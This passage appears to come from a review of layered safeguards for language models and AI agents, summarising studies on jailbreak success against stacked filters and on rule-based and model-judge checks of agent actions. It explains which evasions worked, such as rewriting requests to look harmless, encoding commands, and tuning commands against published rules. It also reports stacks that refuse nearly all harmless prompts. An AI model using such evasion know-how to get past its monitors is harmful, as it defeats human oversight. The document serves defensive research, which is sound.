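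0.74² + 0.62 × 0.74 × 0.26 = 0.67

Two imaginary layers that do nothing would therefore seem to cut attack success from 74% to 67%. Alotaibi and Ahmed also attacked four pairs of layers as small stacks and measured success rates 7 to 9 points above this kind of estimate. They attribute such gaps to interactions between layers, but luck could account for nearly all of the difference in the pairs. They advise operators to attack the assembled stack instead of estimating attack success from its parts, which is good advice under either explanation.

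The measurements modestly support stacking weak layers. Six layers together did 7 points better than the best one alone, but each of the four pairs did no better than its stronger layer alone.

### A strong layer that depended on the attack

The rewriting model's success is a reason to hesitate before discarding every safeguard except the guard model, which these results might otherwise justify. It got past the guard model 19% of the time, compared with 3% for the genetic search, even though it tested a thirtieth as many candidates. Alotaibi and Ahmed explain that the genetic search surrounded requests with sentences that the guard model classified as a jailbreak, while the rewriting model changed the requests themselves to look harmless.

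They add that the guard is still useful because 81% of the rewriting model's attempts failed against it. That seems too generous, since 78% failed with no safeguard at all, so the guard made little difference. The priming prompt showed the opposite pattern. It had made no difference to the genetic search, but it cut the rewriting model's success from 22% to 7%. This supports keeping a layer that looks redundant in one test if it helps against another kind of attack.

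### Seven layers and harmless users

The full stack refused 83% of the harmless prompts in the benchmark. Tested separately, each layer refused between 8% and 39%, and 60% of the prompts were refused by at least one layer. Another 23% were refused only by the full stack. The priming prompt and the aggregator change what the model writes instead of just passing or blocking it, so together they can cause refusals that neither causes alone.

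These prompts are a hard test because the benchmark's designers wrote them to resemble the harmful ones. Ordinary users would see fewer refusals, but an operator who tested only on ordinary text could easily miss the problem. Alotaibi and Ahmed set the detectors' thresholds to block about 1% of a general collection of instructions, and at that setting the middle probe refused a quarter of the harmless look-alikes. On another set of harmless prompts that models tend to refuse, the stack refused 398 of 400.

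Without the guard model, the other six layers refused 82% of the harmless look-alikes but stopped only 43% of the attacks. On Llama 2, which refuses much more readily than Vicuna, the full seven-layer stack stopped all 300 attacks but also refused all 500 harmless prompts, the same result as a program that refuses everything.

Both target models are small and date from 2023, and each attack was a single message, so the exact percentages are unlikely to hold for current commercial systems. The errors in calculating a stack's strength from its parts would arise with any model.

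### Hand-written rules beside model judges

Yang studied five layers that check an AI agent's actions, such as running a command, before the agent takes them. The test used 1,119 actions from three collections, with each action labeled as one a safeguard should allow, warn about or block. Yang measured misses on the 560 actions labeled "block". One layer used hand-written rules to look for patterns in the action's text. The other four were language models acting as judges, including three versions of Claude (Haiku, Sonnet and Opus) and one OpenAI model.

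To show what a stack gains, Yang converts its joint miss rate into "multiplication-equivalent layers", the number of independent layers that would miss the same share. Haiku and Opus each missed 59 of the 560 dangerous actions, or 10.5%. If their misses had been independent, they would have missed about 1.1% together. They actually missed 29, or 5.2%. The number n of independent layers that would do this satisfies

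0.105ⁿ = 0.052

so n = ln 0.052 / ln 0.105 = 1.3. The operator runs two judges and gets the protection of 1.3. If the layers have different miss rates p₁ to p_N, the formula becomes

n = N × ln(joint miss rate) / (ln p₁ + ln p₂ + … + ln p_N)

The rules alone missed 75 of the 560 actions, more than either Haiku or Opus missed alone. But only 7 actions got past both the rules and Opus, about as many as expected if their misses were independent. Since 29 got past both Haiku and Opus, an operator already using Opus would miss fewer actions by adding the rules than by adding Haiku.

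Judges could also send an action to a human for review. The figures for Haiku and Opus above count a review as a catch, but the next table counts it as a miss because Yang's stacks had no human reviewer. The OpenAI judge sent 47 dangerous actions for review, and its miss rate was 1.4% with reviews counted as catches and 9.8% with them counted as misses.

| Stack | Joint misses out of 560 | Equivalent layers |
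|---|---|---|
| Two judges (six pairs) | 27 to 53 | 1.22 to 1.44 |
| Three Claude judges | 32 | 1.46 |
| Four judges | 19 | 1.65 |
| Rules and one judge (four pairs) | 7 to 14 | 1.86 to 2.09 |
| Rules and four judges | 2 | 2.77 |

On this measure, the rules combined with any one judge did better than all four judges together. Yang also started with each trio of judges and compared adding the rules with adding the fourth judge. Summed over the four trios, the rules stopped 86 additional dangerous actions and the fourth judge stopped 22. On the lenient count, the figures were 31 and 21.

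Using judges from different companies helped little. Yang later added a judge from DeepSeek. Pairing it with each of the other judges was worth 1.26 to 1.34 layers, while pairing it with the rules was worth 1.83.

This is the best evidence for keeping hand-written rules when a better detector is available. Rules also have the practical advantage of giving the same answers until somebody edits them. This advantage became clear by accident during the study, when the service used a different version of Opus from the one Yang had requested for 50 of the 112 batches of actions. Versions of a model can perform very differently. One version of Sonnet missed 95 dangerous actions and raised 4 false alarms on 379 harmless ones, while an older version missed 21 and raised 76, although the test conditions also differed somewhat.

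### Why the judges miss the same actions

The judges' failures may overlap because some actions are hard to recognise as dangerous, as in Eckhardt and Lee's model of coincident failures. In that case, replacing one judge with another will help only if the new judge misses different actions. The judges may instead share a specific weakness, such as an inability to recognise encoded commands, which a designer could find and fix.

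Alotaibi and Ahmed measured a request's difficulty by how often the attack succeeded on it with no safeguard. On Vicuna, controlling for difficulty removed 71% of the average correlation between layers, or 83% when estimated with a statistical model. On Llama 2 it removed only 34%. The results could be explained without a shared weakness, which they had expected to find because every layer protects the same model.

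Yang measured an action's difficulty by how many of the other layers missed it, and attributed between 32% and 62% of the judges' excess joint misses to difficulty. The share depended on which other layers the measure included and how it counted reviews. Including the rules lowered the share, because the actions they missed were not especially likely to be ones the judges found hard. Yang concludes that the data cannot settle the share and that nobody should treat the remainder as evidence of a common blind spot.

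Yang also tested whether judges share a blind spot for disguised commands by marking the 65 dangerous actions that hid a command in encoded or indirect form. Pairs of judges missed these together less often than other dangerous actions of similar difficulty, whereas a shared blind spot would make joint misses more frequent. The comparison involves at most three joint misses for any pair, so it can rule out only a strong effect.

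### Limits of the case for rules

The default rules do not cover cloud services, user accounts or automated software builds, and in the collection about these they missed 46 of 87 dangerous actions, or 52.9%. They missed about 6% in each of the other two collections. Even a fully independent layer that misses 53% of attacks stops only about half of those the other layer lets through.

Yang added a set of rules for cloud services, which cut the rule layer's own miss rate by a fifth. The stacks caught no more than before, because the judges already caught every additional action the new rules caught. An operator who evaluated the new rules only by their own detection rate would have thought them a success. This was only one set of rules, and others might catch actions that the judges miss.

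Yang's test found no correlation between the failures of the rules and those of the judges, but it did not establish that they fail independently. Before running the test, Yang had required that the odds of a rule miss differ by less than a factor of two between actions the judge missed and actions it caught. None of the four pairs met this standard. For three of them, the data were so sparse that even a perfect result would have been too uncertain to pass.

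All three collections also came from the project that wrote the rules. When Yang tested 558 risky pieces of code from another research team, the rules missed 431 and the judges each missed between 336 and 407. Yang measured overlap on a scale where 0 means two layers' misses overlap as much as possible and 1 means they are independent. The rules paired with a judge scored 0.43 to 0.49, compared with 0.86 to 1.10 on the original collections. Pairs of judges scored 0.11 to 0.19, so the rules still complemented a judge better than another judge did, but by a smaller margin.

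The largest gap is the lack of an adaptive attacker. Yang's project has published its rules, so an attacker can privately revise a command until it matches none of them. If every attacker did this, the rules would catch nothing, and the joint miss rate of the rules and Opus would rise from 1.3% to 10.5%, which is the miss rate of Opus on its own. An attacker who also adapted to Opus would evade detection even more often.

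The outcome depends on whether the same disguise can get past both layers. Encoding a command may hide it from a pattern but make it look more suspicious to a judge, and the 65 disguised actions are weak evidence of this. None of the three studies tested this by attacking a stack that combined hand-written rules with a model judge.
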